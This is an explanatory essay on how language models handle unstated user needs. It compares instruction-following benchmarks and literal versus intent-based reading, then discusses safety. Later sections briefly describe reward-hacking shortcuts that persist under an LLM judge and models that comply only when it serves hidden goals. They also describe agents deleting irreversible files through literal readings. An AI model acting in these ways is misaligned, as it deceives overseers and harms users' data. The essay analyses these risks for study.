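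*AURA* (2026) also suggests that how well a system meets unstated needs depends a lot on what it sets out to do. On 100 questions that each implied a further need, a system that answered literally scored 0.22 out of 1 for covering that need. An ordinary agent scored 0.73, and one that first inferred the user's intent scored 0.80. In one check, the benefit of inferring intent almost disappeared when the prompt had no worked examples.

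Special-purpose design can matter more than size. *Disentangling Long-Term Memory via Latent Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) tests whether a model can infer preferences that a person has shown only through their behaviour in a long history. A 4B model with a purpose-built memory scored 62.9 on shorter histories and 51.9 on longer ones, while GPT-5-Chat, a far more capable model in general, scored 45.6 and 41.4.

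The best results so far vary widely, but they can't be ranked against each other because most of these benchmarks select hard cases and each defines a pass differently.

| Benchmark | What the model must do | Best model tested | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF | Meet every criterion in an expert's list | GPT-5 | 77.9 |
| WildIFEval | Meet every constraint in a real user's request | DeepSeek-V3 | About 70 |
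| Implicit Intelligence | Meet every requirement of a phone task, stated or not | GPT-5.2-pro | 48.3 |
| ProactBench, after the task | Offer specific help that nobody asked for | GPT-5.5 | 37.2 |
| AgentIF | Meet every constraint in an agent's instructions | QwQ-32B | 27.2 |

None of these tests covers the models released in the second half of 2026, which may do considerably better.

### Implied meaning and model size

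Linguists study a simpler form of unstated meaning called scalar implicature. If somebody says that some cookies were eaten, most listeners infer that not all of them were, although the sentence would still be true if all of them had been eaten. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Cho, 2026) tested whether models make this inference for 60 pairs of weaker and stronger words, such as "good" and "excellent", in 6,000 sentences.

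Larger Qwen2 models did not consistently do better than smaller ones. In Google's older Flan-T5 family, larger models generally did better when asked directly what they could conclude. The answers also depended heavily on the method. When Cho compared the probabilities the Qwen models gave to the two possible continuations, the models seldom favored the implied meaning. When Cho asked them to choose between the two, they in some cases chose the implied meaning almost every time.

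This is weak evidence about current models. The largest Qwen2 model tested has 7 billion parameters, and some scores were so high that a trend with size would be hard to see. Accuracy is also a questionable measure here because it treats the implied reading as correct every time, but people draw the inference much less reliably for some pairs than for others. Few listeners conclude from "the coffee is warm" that it isn't hot, so a model that understood people perfectly would not score 100%.

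### When better obedience means more literal reading

Developers have described some of their more obedient models as more literal. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) warned that GPT-4.1 follows instructions more closely and literally than earlier models, which inferred intent more freely. OpenAI presented this as making the model easier to steer, since one clear sentence is usually enough to correct it, although the user has to write that sentence.

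When Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it similarly called the model substantially better at following instructions, but warned that prompts written for earlier models could give unexpected results. Earlier models had read instructions loosely or skipped parts of them, while Opus 4.7 "takes the instructions literally".

That description may mix two different changes. A model improves when it stops skipping parts of a prompt, but it may lose something when it starts reading instructions more literally, if the looser reading was closer to what the user meant.

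A model that follows instructions literally may still recognise what the user probably wants. It may follow the wording anyway because its training rewarded that or because developers who build products on it need predictable behaviour. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026) fits this reading. It describes the model as better than its predecessor at handling ambiguity, but also advises users to state their intent, constraints and criteria for success in the first message.

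ProactBench, which tests whether models notice unstated needs, provides a rough outside check. Harfi and colleagues had three judge models from different companies regrade 50 sampled conversations. Opus 4.7 scored 57.8, 63.3 and 59.3, while the top model under each judge scored 69.2, 64.6 and 64.6. The largest gap was with GPT-5.4 as the judge and GPT-5.5 in the lead, and GPT-5.4 may favour its own family. Under the other two judges, Opus 4.7 was close to the best, even though its developer calls it literal. GPT-4.1's low score on Implicit Intelligence suggests instead that literal models are worse at noticing unstated needs, but GPT-4.1 was also one of the oldest models in that test.

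Neither company treats literal reading as a goal in itself. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which the company published in January 2026 and uses in training, calls for reading requests neither too literally nor too liberally, with attention to underlying goals and unstated standards. If a user asks for a shorter version of a cover letter, deleting the last paragraph would be too literal, and rewriting the letter for a different job would be too liberal. IFEval can't measure whether a model avoids both mistakes, because its program would accept any letter under a set word limit.

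### Does understanding make a model safer?

Understanding what a user wants can help an agent avoid accidents. A quarter of the scenarios in Implicit Intelligence involve actions that can't be undone. In one, a user asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space. An agent that takes this literally might delete the largest old files, including active projects and files with no backup. More capable models were usually safer in this sense, but even the best, Claude Opus 4.5, passed only 50.0% of these scenarios. GPT-OSS-20B passed 8.9%.

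A bigger question is whether understanding what people want makes it easier to build AI systems that pursue it. Writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom had warned for years that human values are complicated and hard to specify, so a powerful system might pursue a flawed version of them with terrible results. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) replied that language models had made part of this problem look easier than expected.

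Barnett argued that part of the difficulty of alignment was supposed to be finding any procedure that could judge outcomes about as well as a reasonable person, and that GPT-4 can do this fairly well for ordinary cases. A developer can describe a situation, ask GPT-4 whether it is acceptable, and use the answer, for example as a reward when training another system. Barnett concluded that people who had expected this to be very hard should become somewhat more optimistic. Barnett did not claim that alignment as a whole was solved, or that the earlier writers had expected AI never to understand human values.

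Yudkowsky and others replied that they had always expected a sufficiently intelligent system to know what people want. The hard part was making it do what they want. A con artist, for example, understands a victim's wishes and uses that understanding against them. Rob Bensinger had made the same point in the title of a 2013 essay, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*.

A model can't reliably do what people want without understanding what that is, so better understanding removes one possible cause of failure. But we still wouldn't know how the model will use that understanding. Compliance scores can't show this, because a model whose goal is to help and a model that obeys only when that serves some other goal would pass the same checks.

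The practical disagreement is over how well a model's judgement holds up when another model trains against it. A judge that recognises good answers among ordinary ones may still be fooled by answers that a model has learned to write to get high scores from it. In a small-scale example from experiments with constraints, adding an LLM judge of intent to the reward roughly halved the rate of known shortcuts in Guo and colleagues' model but didn't eliminate them. Both optimists and pessimists can cite this result, but pessimists are mostly worried about systems far more capable than the judge, which this experiment didn't involve.

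### Obedience to whom?

Even a model that understands users perfectly and does what they want is dangerous if some of them want to cause harm. The purpose of a request doesn't affect a checking program's result. A fraudulent email can pass "under 150 words" and "no exclamation marks" as easily as an honest one, and a polite refusal would fail if it left out keywords that the prompt also required.

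This problem appears in real data. Lior and colleagues read through WildIFEval and found that, even after filtering out toxic language, some of the requests with many constraints were attempts to trick a model into making toxic or controversial statements. A model scores higher by complying with such requests, while a safer model might refuse.

Better understanding could also help with this, since a model that recognizes the purpose behind a request can more easily refuse it. But safety then depends on what the model does when a user's wishes conflict with other people's interests, and a test of obedience doesn't measure that.

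### Safety scores that track capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested the extent to which safety benchmarks measure something other than general ability. They ran many models on standard capability tests, combined each model's results into a single capability score, and calculated how strongly that score correlated with results on each safety benchmark.

Scores on many of the benchmarks correlated highly with model capability, including some benchmarks meant to test truthfulness and moral knowledge. On others, more capable models did no better or even worse. One of these measures knowledge that could help someone build weapons, so models that know more are rated less safe. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

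Their method gives reason for caution about treating instruction following as a safety measure. In ProactBench's comparison, IFEval belongs to a group of six benchmarks that correlate with one another at between 0.64 and 0.97, and the other five test knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. A higher IFEval score may therefore mostly reflect a more capable model. That can still be good news, because safety researchers don't have to work for a useful property that comes with capability. But a higher score can't show that safety is keeping pace with the risks that capability also brings.

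These measures can diverge. When Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, it reported that the model followed instructions substantially better than Opus 4.6 but had a similar overall safety profile. The newer model was better at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, but modestly more prone to give overly detailed harm-reduction advice about controlled substances. Its overall rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's automated audit fell only modestly.

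In the same audit, Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, had the lowest rate of misaligned behaviour. This supports the view that capability and good behaviour can improve together, although it is one developer's assessment of its own models. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model but limited its release because of what it could do in cybersecurity.
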